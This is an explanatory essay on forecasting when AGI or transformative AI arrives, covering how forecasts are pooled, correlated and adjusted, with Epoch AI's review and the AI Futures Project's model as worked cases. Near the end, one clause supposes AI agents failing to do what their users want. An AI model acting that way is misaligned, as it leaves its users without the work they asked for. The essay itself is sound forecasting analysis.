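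Forecasting sites update faster. At the end of 2025, combined forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus had fallen from about 50 years away to about five. Forecasts should change with new evidence, but they shouldn't keep moving in the same direction, because forecasters who notice the pattern can adjust in advance. The long decline suggests that earlier forecasts responded too slowly to new evidence.

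Experts who work on the measurements can be surprised too. In an informal poll, ten METR staff members gave an average probability of 29% that the time horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026. By November it had reached about a working week. This suggests that following a trend closely isn't enough to predict it, though one result doesn't show that 29% was a bad estimate.

Individual forecasts in 2026 mostly moved earlier. In March Paul Christiano, an AI researcher working for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that timelines of one to four years were "consistent with existing trends". In July Wiblin said the year's evidence had moved his timeline about a year earlier, which he thought was typical of people who follow the subject closely. He considered fully automated AI research plausible in 2028, but still saw a very real chance of a slower path lasting until the mid-2030s.

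### How Karnofsky combined the evidence in 2021

Karnofsky had early versions of several of these sources when he gave his probabilities for 2036, 2060 and 2100. He considered the biological anchors model alongside Davidson's base rates, surveys of AI researchers and the work on economic growth.

| Transformative AI or AGI | By 2036 | Around mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's curve | 17% | 46% by 2050 | Almost 80% |
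| Davidson's base rates | 8% | – | 20% |
| Karnofsky | At least 10% | 50% by 2060 | About 67% |

According to Davidson's report on growth, the surveys of the time roughly agreed with Cotra. Davidson's base rates were therefore the most sceptical of the numerical forecasts, especially for the end of the century.

Karnofsky didn't calculate a weighted average, but one that gave Cotra's biological anchors model 78% of the weight and Davidson's base rate 22% would fit his forecasts. It would combine their estimates of 80% and 20% by 2100 into his 67%. The same weights would give 15% for 2036, which is consistent with his "at least 10%".

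That seems a reasonable balance for 2021. The base rate leaves out almost everything specific to AI, so it should count for less as better evidence appears. It still gave Karnofsky a reason to stay below Cotra's figure for 2100, since her model could be wrong in ways neither of them had noticed. The growth evidence mainly showed that his probabilities didn't conflict with economics.

### When to move toward other people's views

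Forecasters also use one another's forecasts as evidence. It makes sense to move toward someone else's estimate if they know something relevant or have better judgement about the question. How far to move depends on whether they are forecasting the same event and whether they reached their view independently. Employees of AI companies have seen models that outsiders haven't, but they have reasons to be enthusiastic about their own products.

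Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that (uplift − 1) was doubling about every two months, or about every three and a half after correcting for an unusually large jump from one new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the true figure was longer. With a doubling time of three and a half months, his calculation would give a wait of 15 months instead of 21.

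This kind of deference is sensible, but it causes double counting, which forecasters avoid by sharing their independent impressions. Suppose Ann's own reasoning gives 2030 and Ben's gives 2040. Ben respects Ann, so he moves halfway toward her date and publishes 2035. A third forecaster who averages the published dates gets 2032 or 2033, although the two original views average 2035. Ann's reasoning gets three-quarters of the weight because it also makes up half of Ben's date. In the same way, someone who averages the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Greenblatt partly double-counts Lifland's and Greenblatt's.

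Forecasters can also agree because they rely on the same facts. When coding agents improved sharply in late 2025, time horizons, AI revenue and reported uplift all rose. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating each trend gave nearly the same date for Automated Coder, which made him slightly more confident. He was right to treat the agreement as some evidence, but the three trends partly measure the same thing, and he had chosen the inputs for all of them. His group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased toward values that confirmed their existing views.

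Deferring to peers can move different parts of a forecast in opposite directions. One commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* started from a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Deferring moved his median later but also raised his probability of very short timelines. This can happen when some of a forecaster's peers have shorter timelines than he does and others have longer ones.

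### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord thinks expert disagreement should make almost everyone less certain. Many well-informed people from different fields have studied the question and reached very different dates. Someone who settles on a narrow range has to believe that hardly any of these people see the matter more clearly than she does, but Ord points out that when she disagrees with someone equally able, the other person is right about half the time.

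Ord adds that the experts' distributions are wide. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their distributions overlapped a great deal, and Ord thinks a mixture of the three would be a reasonable forecast. His own median for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred.

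How wide a forecaster's range should be depends on whose judgment she considers as good as her own. If she agrees with the AI Futures Project that most experts haven't thought hard about the question, she can give the large surveys little weight, and her range will be narrower than Ord's. She should still take seriously the disagreement among people who have studied the question closely. That disagreement may be shrinking, since Ord notes that Kokotajlo's distribution moved later and Erdil's moved earlier between 2023 and March 2026.

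Some of the spread also comes from vague definitions. Ord's examples of a transformative threshold include AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable and AI that has doubled the rate of technological progress. A commenter objected that these could happen at quite different times. Ord agreed, but said that if he used a more precise milestone, he would also have to forecast how it relates to the events that matter for planning. A forecaster who combines other people's distributions without checking their milestones will get a wider range than the real disagreement justifies.

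Ord mainly asks what people should do given so much uncertainty. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then, so writing one keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. The same commenter who gave a 50% chance within five years replied that most people should still focus on early arrival, because their work would matter more then. A broad distribution is compatible with either choice. If work aimed at early arrival does three times as much good when AI comes early, a 25% chance of that justifies as much effort as a 75% chance of late arrival.

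## How can several forecasts be combined into one distribution?

Ord suggested mixing the forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil. This is a form of pooling, which means combining several probability estimates by a stated rule. The two main rules average either the probabilities or the odds, and they often give similar answers. The choice between them tends to matter less than the weight given to each forecast and how far the forecasts share the same errors.

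### Averaging probabilities and averaging odds

Suppose three forecasters give transformative AI a 10%, 30% and 70% chance of arriving by some year. The arithmetic mean is

(10% + 30% + 70%) / 3 = 37%

Someone who trusts some forecasters more than others can take a weighted average of their probabilities, using weights that add up to one. Statisticians call this a linear opinion pool.

To average the odds instead, she converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p). Here the odds are 1/9, 3/7 and 7/3. She multiplies them together, takes the cube root because there are three, and converts back:

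pooled odds = (1/9 × 3/7 × 7/3)^(1/3) = 0.48

pooled probability = 0.48 / 1.48 = 32%

One way to combine forecasts is to take the geometric mean of their odds, which is equivalent to what many forecasters call averaging log odds. Statisticians have proposed many other rules, and *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) classifies many of them. The simplest is to take the median forecast.

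The rules differ most when one forecaster is very confident:

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 30%, 70% | 37% | 32% | 30% |
| 1%, 30%, 70% | 34% | 18% | 30% |
| 0.1%, 30%, 70% | 33% | 9% | 30% |

Whether the pooled figure should fall to 9% depends on why the lowest forecaster is so sure. If she knows about an obstacle that the others have missed, the arithmetic mean discards most of that information. But the geometric mean lowers the pooled figure too much if she is merely overconfident.

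Readers of the LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* debated a case in which nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain. The geometric mean is about one in 20 million. But another reader described a question on which nine people make the same naive calculation and the tenth has looked up the answer. The numbers could be the same in both cases, so no rule that uses only the numbers can get both right.

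#### When to average probabilities

The arithmetic mean is the right rule when the forecasts come from rival models and the forecaster doesn't know which one is roughly right. Suppose one model assumes that AI will come from larger language models, and another that it will come from simulating a human brain. By the laws of probability, the overall probability of arrival is then the average of the two models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its assumption is true.

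Taking the geometric mean of odds can produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. In an example adapted from the same post, one forecaster gives a 50% chance of arrival by 2035, 25% from 2036 to 2050 and 25% later. Another gives 25%, 50% and 25%, and a third gives 25%, 25% and 50%. The arithmetic mean gives each period one-third. The geometric mean of odds gives each period about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%.

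A forecaster can avoid the missing 2.5% by pooling the probabilities of arrival by 2035 and by 2050, then subtracting to get the probability for each period. But this gives the middle period 35% and the other two 32.5% each, even though the three forecasters as a group favored no period over another.

#### When to average odds

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend when each forecast is already somebody's considered judgement, based on much of the same evidence. One advantage is that if the forecasters agree on how strong a new piece of evidence is, updating before pooling gives the same result as updating after. Suppose all three forecasters see a result that is three times as likely if transformative AI is coming by the year in question as if it isn't. Each triples her odds, so 10%, 30% and 70% become 25%, 56% and 88%, which pool to 59%. Pooling the old forecasts and then tripling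 the pooled odds also gives 59%.

The arithmetic mean gives 56% if the forecasters update before pooling and 63% if they pool first. The order matters only because the weights are kept fixed. If the weights represent how likely each forecaster's model is to be right, the new result should change them too, because it is less surprising to the forecaster who said 70% than to the one who said 10%. With updated weights, the arithmetic mean gives 63% in either order.

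*Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a modified average of log odds on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts, and found it more accurate than several widely used alternatives. Commenters on *Average probabilities, not log odds* reported that averaging log odds and taking the median also beat the arithmetic mean on the forecasting site Metaculus. These results apply only loosely to transformative AI, because they come from many separate yes-or-no questions that had been settled, whereas its arrival date is a single unsettled question whose forecasters disagree about which theory of AI progress to use.

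#### Pushing the average outwards

Satopää and colleagues modified the pooled odds by raising them to a power greater than one, which moves the probability away from 50%. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, found that averaged probabilities match reality better after this kind of adjustment. One reason is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence and stays cautious because of what she doesn't know, but the group as a whole knows more than any one member.

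For example, suppose two experts both start at 50%, and each finds separate evidence that lowers her estimate to 25%, or odds of three to one against. Combining their evidence multiplies the odds to nine to one against, so the probability should be 10%, which is lower than either expert's forecast.

With timelines, it is hard to say whether to adjust the pooled probability up or down. Raising the pooled odds in the running example to the power of 1.5 lowers the probability from 32% to 25%. This assumes that the forecasters started from 50%, which is a strange starting point for a particular year. If they started from 10% and their evidence raised it, the adjustment should be upwards. Applying the same power to the change in odds from 10% gives a pooled probability of 50%.

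Pushing every cumulative probability in a timeline away from 50% makes the distribution narrower, since it lowers the early probabilities and raises the late ones. That is reasonable if the forecasters have separate evidence, but people who forecast AI mostly read the same benchmark results and one another's posts.

### Why averaging medians hides disagreement

A forecaster can combine several forecasts into one distribution by applying a pooling rule to their probabilities for each year. Averaging only the medians loses the information in the rest of each distribution.

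Suppose Ann is sure that transformative AI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, with each year equally likely, and Ben is equally sure about 2038 to 2042. Averaging their medians gives 2035, and averaging the other percentiles in the same way gives a narrow distribution from 2033 to 2037, years that both Ann and Ben rule out. Mixing the two distributions equally gives a 10% chance to each of the ten years that either of them considers possible.

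The width of a mixture has two parts:

variance of the mixture = average variance of the forecasts + variance of their means

Ann's and Ben's distributions each have a variance of 2, and their means, 2030 and 2040, have a variance of 25. The mixture's variance is the sum of these, 27, so its standard deviation is about five years, compared with 1.4 years for the averaged percentiles. Nearly all of the mixture's width comes from the disagreement between Ann and Ben. The geometric mean of odds is undefined for arrival by 2035, because Ann's probability is 100% and Ben's is 0%.

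Averaging makes sense when people are making noisy estimates of the same quantity. If two analysts estimate how many FLOP a dollar bought last year, one too high and the other too low, the average will probably be closer to the truth. Ann and Ben could be making that kind of error, but people whose timelines are ten years apart usually disagree about how AI will develop, and one of them may be right. So it makes sense to average estimates of a measurable input, but to mix forecasts that rest on different views of how AI will develop.

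### What to do about a model that may be wrong

Mixing is also the standard way to allow for the possibility that a model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is really the probability of the event given that the argument behind it is sound. The overall probability is

P(event) = P(event if the model is sound) × P(sound) + P(event if it is not) × P(not sound)

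If a model gives a 60% chance of transformative AI by some year, the forecaster trusts it at 80%, and she would otherwise say 30%, the result is

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 48% + 6% = 54%

Ord and colleagues considered catastrophes such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. They thought the correction would usually be trivial for events of moderate probability. Timeline models are different because a forecaster may think there is a 20% chance or more that the model is wrong, which makes the correction several percentage points even in the middle of the distribution.

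#### The fallback figure

The 30% in this calculation needs a separate justification. It is the probability the forecaster would give after learning that the model is wrong, so it depends on how the model is likely to fail. Ord and colleagues say this term is generally even harder to estimate than the chance of a flaw.

Suppose the forecaster would give a 90% chance of arrival by the year in question if the model is wrong because researchers find a method that needs much less compute, and 10% if it is wrong because of an obstacle such as a lack of training data. If she thinks the obstacle is three times as likely as the method, her fallback probability is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%. If she thinks the method is three times as likely as the obstacle, her fallback probability is 70%, and doubting the model raises her overall probability from 60% to 62%.

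Doubt about a model therefore doesn't by itself favour later dates. A forecaster who adds five years "because the model might be wrong" has assumed that its dates are more likely to be too early than too late. She may have good reasons for that assumption, but she should give them.

Doubt usually does make a distribution wider. In this invented example, the forecaster trusts the model at 80% throughout:

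| Arrival by | Model | Fallback | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| 2032 | 60% | 30% | 54% |
| 2040 | 98% | 55% | 89% |

The chance of arrival by 2028 almost triples, while the chance of waiting until after 2040 rises from 2% to 11%. Ord and colleagues make the general point that almost any fallback will be higher than a model's probability if that probability is close to zero, and lower if it is close to 100%.

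A base rate like Davidson's is a natural starting point for a fallback because it doesn't depend on any estimate of the compute requirement. Weights of 78% on Cotra's curve and 22% on Davidson's base rates, which would reproduce Karnofsky's figure for 2100, can be read as using the base rates as the fallback. But a forecaster who loses faith in her model still knows what people have learned about AI since 1956, including, in 2026, that AI can finish a week's worth of programming.

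#### How much to trust the model

Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is sound by splitting it into three parts: the background theory, the model built on it, and the calculations. For a compute-based timeline, the theory might be that AI improves reliably with effective compute, and the model would include a specific estimate of how much effective compute transformative AI requires. A forecaster who gives the theory 90%, the model 90% if the theory holds, and the calculations 99% would put the chance that the argument is sound at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.99, or about 80%.

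A 99% probability that the calculations are correct may be too high. Ord and colleagues cite audits that found errors in about 88% of real-world spreadsheets, though most of these errors won't change the answer much. They require a theory or model only to be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question at hand. A timeline model that gets many details wrong can still be adequate for distinguishing 2030 from 2060, but useless for distinguishing 2030 from 2032.

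A second argument for the same conclusion can reduce the doubt if it could still be sound when the first is not. If two models each have a 20% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 4%. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 15% chance of being false, the chance that both are unsound is at least 15%, however much the models differ otherwise.

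### How much several similar forecasts are worth

The same problem arises when a forecaster averages dates. The usual measure is how strongly the errors of the forecasts are correlated, on a scale where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. Suppose n forecasts are equally accurate, and every pair has a correlation of r. The average of their errors has a variance of

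variance of one forecast × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent forecasts, the variance would be divided by n. Comparing the two shows how many independent forecasts the group is worth:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) gives a formula for how many independent forecasts a set of correlated forecasts is equivalent to. For three forecasts with a correlation of 0.8, the answer is 3 / 2.6, or about 1.15. If each forecast is typically off by three years, the average of these three would be off by about 2.8 years, compared with about 1.7 years if they were independent.

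| Number of forecasts | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.8 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.98 | 1.25 |

The equivalent number can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.8, a hundred forecasts are worth no more than one and a quarter.

Experts' estimates are often highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* estimated how many advertising pages the magazine would sell. The average correlation between their estimates was 0.60. If their errors were just as correlated, the 13 would be about as informative as 1.6 independent forecasters. Other studies have found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 among medical experts and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling.

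Those researchers could compare experts' answers on many cases. Timeline forecasters have only one case, whose answer nobody knows yet, so they have to guess r from how the forecasts were made. According to Broomell and Budescu, experts give similar answers because they have similar training, see the same data, use the same methods and discuss their opinions in public. All of this is true of people who forecast AI. In Broomell and Budescu's mathematical model, one of the most important influences on how much experts agree is how closely the pieces of evidence are related. Two forecasters who rely on different evidence will still tend to agree if both kinds of evidence rise and fall together, as AI revenue and coding ability do.

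A forecaster should therefore prefer sources that could be wrong for different reasons. A mediocre forecast based on economic history may improve the average more than another excellent forecast based on time horizons.

### Epoch AI's weighted review

Epoch AI applied several of these ideas in its 2023 review of published timelines. Eight staff members weighted five models by how likely they thought each model's assumptions and methods were to be essentially accurate. They also weighted five judgement-based forecasts by how well calibrated they thought each source was on this question. Epoch averaged the staff's weights, then pooled the models and the judgement-based forecasts separately.

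| Source | Average weight | Probability by 2050 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Cotra's biological anchors | 50% | 47% | 2052 |
| Davidson's base rates | 28% | 11% | After 2100 |
| Past shifts to faster economic growth | 16% | 8% | After 2100 |
| Simulating a whole human brain | 3% | 25% | 2064 |
| Rate of major AI discoveries | 3% | 8% | After 3000 |
| Pooled by arithmetic mean | | 27% | 2089 |
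| **Judgements** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 40% | 60% | 2043 |
| Metaculus | 23% | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's own view, 2022 | 17% | 60% | 2040 |
| Karnofsky | 12% | 44% | 2060 |
| 2022 survey of AI researchers | 8% | 40% | 2059 |
| Pooled by geometric mean of odds | | 57% | 2045 |

Epoch combined the models' forecasts with an arithmetic mean because each model starts from different assumptions, and it treated each model's weight as the probability that its assumptions are correct. It combined the forecasters' judgements by averaging their odds because each forecaster had already considered many factors.

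The reasoning behind the judgements seems sound, but the models aren't quite rivals of which only one is right. Davidson's base rates are not a competing theory of how AI develops, so they could be reasonable while Cotra's model is also adequate. The weights also leave no probability for all five models being wrong, and a forecaster who wanted to allow for that would have to add a fallback.

The pooled medians are 44 years apart, and the different pooling rules don't explain the gap. Applying the geometric mean of odds to the models' published figures for 2050 gives 24%, even further from the judgements' 57% than the arithmetic mean. Epoch concluded that people's judgements reflected a lot of information or reasoning that none of the models contained, probably recent progress in machine learning.

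Epoch also warned that the results for the models were sensitive to the weights and even more sensitive to the pooling rule. For 2050, however, the weights matter more. One staff member gave Cotra's model 83% of the weight, and another gave it 14%. Averaging the published figures with their weights gives probabilities of about 41% and about 16% by 2050. The pooling rule matters more for the late part of the distribution, where some models spread their probability over a thousand years or more.

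Several of the judgements overlap. Cotra's own view came from an updated version of her model, Karnofsky drew on both Cotra and Davidson, and Samotsvety recruited people partly for their success on Metaculus. If the five judgements have a correlation of 0.6, which is only a guess, they carry about as much information as one and a half independent forecasts. A reader who averaged the pooled models with the pooled judgements would count Cotra's model twice, directly and through the people it influenced. Epoch avoided this by keeping the two results separate. It described the models as a way to form a starting view and the judgements as closer to a final one.

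The sources also forecast different events. Samotsvety forecast when a system could pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, while the brain-simulation model estimates when a technology that transformative AI may never need will arrive. Epoch acknowledged this and asked readers to treat the pooled figures with caution. It also said the weights were rough measures of relative trust, not necessarily its staff's all-things-considered views.

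### The AI Futures Project's three methods

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project used time horizons, coding uplift and revenue within a single model as three separate ways to set the effective compute required for an Automated Coder. Each author chose weights for the methods, ran the model with each method, and combined the results as a weighted mixture. They gave uplift the most weight because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of what time horizon or revenue it would correspond to.

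A mixture is sensible here because the three methods give competing answers to the same question, how much effective compute is enough, and nobody knows which indicator is the best guide. If time horizons had implied 2028 and revenue 2035, the mixture would have been wider to reflect that disagreement.

Kokotajlo made his own distribution slightly narrower than the model's because the three methods gave him similar dates. The mixture doesn't narrow automatically when the methods agree. Its variance is the average variance of the three results plus the variance of their means, so even if the means are identical, the mixture is as wide as the average method's distribution. To be more confident than that, Kokotajlo had to treat the methods as separate measurements whose errors partly cancel.

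How far the errors cancel depends on what the methods share. All three use the same projections of computing power and the same account of how AI speeds up AI research, so an error in either would shift all three dates in the same direction. The agreement between the dates can only reassure him about the parts that differ, such as his guess at the time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

If 80% of the variance in each method's error comes from the shared parts, r is 0.8, and averaging three such methods would shrink a 40-month interval to about 37 months, compared with 23 if the methods were independent. Shared errors also make close agreement less surprising. If each method's error has a standard deviation of two years, two independent methods would typically differ by nearly three years, but at r = 0.8 the difference would be little more than one year.

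The methods are also linked because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all three. He said he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, which makes deliberate tuning unlikely but can't rule out unconscious bias. The group tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simplified uplift model's results before he set his own inputs.

Research on forecasting suggests that one person gains relatively little from using several methods. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared the two ways of improving an estimate and found that adding experts generally helped much more than adding methods. The experts in that study were estimating statistical correlations rather than dates, but the AI Futures Project's own figures show a similar pattern. For an Automated Coder, Lifland and colleagues gave these all-things-considered forecasts:

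| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters work together and use the same model, yet their medians span more than two years and their 90th percentiles span forty years. Some of this spread comes from adjustments they made outside the model, but it still suggests that the choice of forecaster affects the answer much more than the choice of method.

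Kokotajlo narrowed his three-year interval by a few months, which is about as much added confidence as agreement among three closely related methods can support. Reading that agreement as three independent confirmations of a date around 2028 would go far beyond what he claimed. The evidence would be much stronger if someone who expected a later date also arrived at 2028 using a model with different assumptions about how AI speeds up research.

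## How do forecasters adjust a model's output by judgement?

A forecaster who takes only one model seriously has to correct its output by asking what the model leaves out and how far each omission would move the date. The AI Futures Project has documented this step unusually well, because its members publish the model's output, their own forecasts and their reasons for the difference. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's median for an Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's, while in August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's differed from the model's by one month. Both had also chosen many of the model's inputs by judgement, so the same hunch could affect the final forecast twice.

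### How the AI Futures Model works

In the model the group released in December 2025, as in Cotra's, effective compute grows until it meets a requirement. The models differ in how they set the requirement and in what makes effective compute grow.

Cotra set the requirement by comparison with the brain. The AI Futures Project used METR's time horizons instead. It related the horizons of past AI systems to the logarithm of their effective compute, then extended that trend to the horizon an Automated Coder would need. The effective compute at that point is the requirement. The group used effective compute rather than calendar date because investment and hiring can't keep growing at their present rates. If growth in effective compute slows, the horizon trend in the model slows too.

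The group also has to choose a shape for the extended trend. If every doubling of the horizon takes the same number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, the trend is exponential. The group expects later doublings to take less, which makes the trend "superexponential". In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland explains that an AI that can complete a hundred-year task already has nearly all the planning and error-correcting skills it needs for a five-hundred-year task, while going from one minute to five may require many unrelated new skills. He gave this kind of trend a probability of about 90% in the new model.

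What makes effective compute grow is partly AI itself. As AI systems approach the requirement, they take over a larger share of coding tasks. Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, although a shortage of computing power for those experiments limits the gain. The model then calculates

research effort = experiments × research taste

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. A team with twice the taste learns twice as much from the same computing power. Research effort improves software efficiency, S, which is the amount by which better algorithms multiply the training compute:

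growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, researchers need about three times as much effort to keep improving software efficiency at the same rate after it has increased tenfold. The model then uses the new effective compute to update the share of coding that AI can do, and the calculation repeats.

After the Automated Coder arrives, research taste matters more than coding, because the company can already write code faster than it can run experiments. Progress can accelerate through taste alone if each tenfold gain in software efficiency improves the AI's taste by more than it raises the effort needed for the next gain. This condition holds in 38% of the simulations with Lifland's inputs. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of AI's effect on research speed would take 20% longer than the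 last.

The group runs its model many times, drawing the inputs from ranges. It says only some of those inputs rest on data and the others are intuitive guesses. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 inputs in the group's model and finds it extremely sensitive to one of them, the amount by which each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Changing that input alone could move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

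A model's structure can affect its forecast as much as its inputs do. The group's previous model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025, forecast a slightly more demanding milestone called the superhuman coder. With median inputs and a superexponential trend, it gave January 2027, while the new model gave December 2031. The group attributed roughly one of those five years to new estimates of inputs, mostly about time horizons. Slower projected growth in compute and staff added a year, and accounting for the computing power that experiments need added another. The other two years came from the new model's lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before the milestone. The old model had assumed that if AI doubled the speed of researchers, software efficiency would improve twice as fast forever, as though ideas never got harder to find.

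### Lifland's and Kokotajlo's corrections in December 2025

With Lifland's inputs, the new model's median for an Automated Coder was late 2030. He chose mid-2032 for himself, mainly for two reasons.

He thought the model probably had unnoticed mistakes and limitations, and that fixing them would make its date later. This view was influenced by his experience with the previous model, which had given December 2028 for a superhuman coder when he had said 2030. By the end of 2025, he thought his own date looked better. He adjusted the new model's date by less because the group had tested it more thoroughly.

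Lifland's other reason was that the model assumes training data improves at the same pace as algorithms, when data could be easier or harder to improve. He guessed that accounting for data would delay the milestone a bit, at least if developers couldn't fully rely on AI-generated data.

His final distribution had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. He moved the model's median later by a year and a half, but its 90th percentile by 23 years, from 2062. The uneven change makes sense if he was worried about the model's structure. If one input is wrong, transformative AI might arrive a few months later than the model predicts, but if the whole approach is wrong, it could arrive decades later.

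The size of his correction is harder to defend than its direction. He corrected by only eighteen months, when the group's own fixes had just moved its model by five years. Better testing is a reason to expect fewer simple bugs, but it does little to show that the new model includes everything important.

Kokotajlo had reasons to adjust the model's forecast both earlier and later. He felt intuitively that an Automated Coder couldn't be more than five years away, considering how far AI had come in the previous five. He also had private information that made him expect it somewhat sooner. But he wanted to err on the side of caution, and he took seriously that current AI systems don't keep learning on the job as people do and need far more data to learn the same thing. He thought either problem might take only a few years to solve, and that AI might automate most AI research even if neither was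 solved.

He was also nervous about relying heavily on time horizons. When he made every doubling equally hard and kept his other inputs, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date moved back to 2030. He doubted he should hold the other inputs fixed, since changing the shape of the trend changes what a given horizon means.

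In the end he kept the model's median but widened the distribution on both sides. He gave a 9% chance of AI progress "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. This is reasonable when several strong considerations point in opposite directions. Their effects on the median cancel out, but any one of them could prove decisive, so very early and very late dates become more likely.

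Keeping the median also required Kokotajlo to go against his intuition about where AI was heading, which conflicted with the model's date. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong and lengthened his timeline, but he still gave the intuition some weight because he thought it had served him well over the previous decade.

### One model, two directions

Lifland thought the model was too early for one milestone and too late for another. In January 2026 his gap between the two was less than half the model's:

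| Median date | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Late 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | About mid-2036 | January 2035 |
| Time between the two | About 5½ years | 2½ years |

The main reason was that the model leaves out AI's effects on hardware and the wider economy. These effects hardly matter before AI can code by itself, so omitting them barely changes the date of the Automated Coder, but they could matter a great deal in the following years. Lifland also expected a company with an enormous supply of AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments, a switch the model doesn't allow for.

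He therefore raised the chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. The three-year figure changed more because factories and chips take longer to improve than software does. He saw unknown mistakes as a reason to expect slower progress at this stage too, but thought the known omissions outweighed them.

To adjust a model that seems "too fast", a forecaster needs to know which part is too fast and whether the milestone she cares about comes before or after that part.

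A forecaster who adds her median gap between milestones to her median for the Automated Coder will also get a date that is too early for the next milestone, because medians don't add when distributions have long late tails. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for the two milestones were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. Both figures can be right. Suppose the Automated Coder is equally likely to take 1, 3 or 8 years, and the next milestone is equally likely to follow 0, 1 or 6 years later, however long the first took. The medians are 3 years and 1 year, which add up to 4. But the nine possible totals are 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8, 9, 9 and 14 years, and their median is 7.

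### Adjusting the simulations themselves

Brendan Halstead avoided that problem in August 2026 by changing the individual simulated histories, or runs, instead of the final medians. He had just made his first set of forecasts with the model. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. That seemed too confident to him, so he cut the probabilities to 60% and 80%.

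According to the AI Futures Project, he had reasons to move the date both earlier and later. He expected more investment than he had the previous December, when the model's projections of computing power were made, and this favoured an earlier date. Early results from a group called P-Zero Research also favoured an earlier date, because they suggested that Anthropic's Opus 5 had matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But AI agents' poor judgement, or their failure to do what their users want, might hold back coding even as their technical skill improved. He also thought unknown problems should make the date later.

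Halstead gave no formula for the cut, but it is easy to see what it amounts to. A forecaster would get the same numbers by trusting the model at 80% and otherwise giving a 20% chance by 2030 and 40% by 2035:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Anyone who thinks those fallback figures are too low for 2026 should make a smaller cut.

He then reweighted the model's runs to match his new view of when the Automated Coder would arrive, and used the reweighted runs to date Top-Expert-Dominating AI. About 70% of the runs had reached the Automated Coder before 2030, 20% between 2030 and 2035, and 10% later. He wanted these shares to be 60%, 20% and 20%, so each early run counts for six-sevenths of its original weight, each middle run keeps its weight, and each late run counts double.

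Reweighting runs preserves any link in the model between the two milestones. With Lifland's December inputs, AI research accelerated at least as sharply as in *AI 2027* in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. If AI turns out to need little compute to automate coding, it probably needs little to go further. Giving more weight to late runs therefore also makes slow progress after the Automated Coder more likely, even if the forecaster doesn't change that part of the model. This helps only if the link is real. Kokotajlo wasn't sure it was, because companies would have accumulated a vast number of chips by the time a late Automated Coder arrived, and progress from there might be extremely fast.

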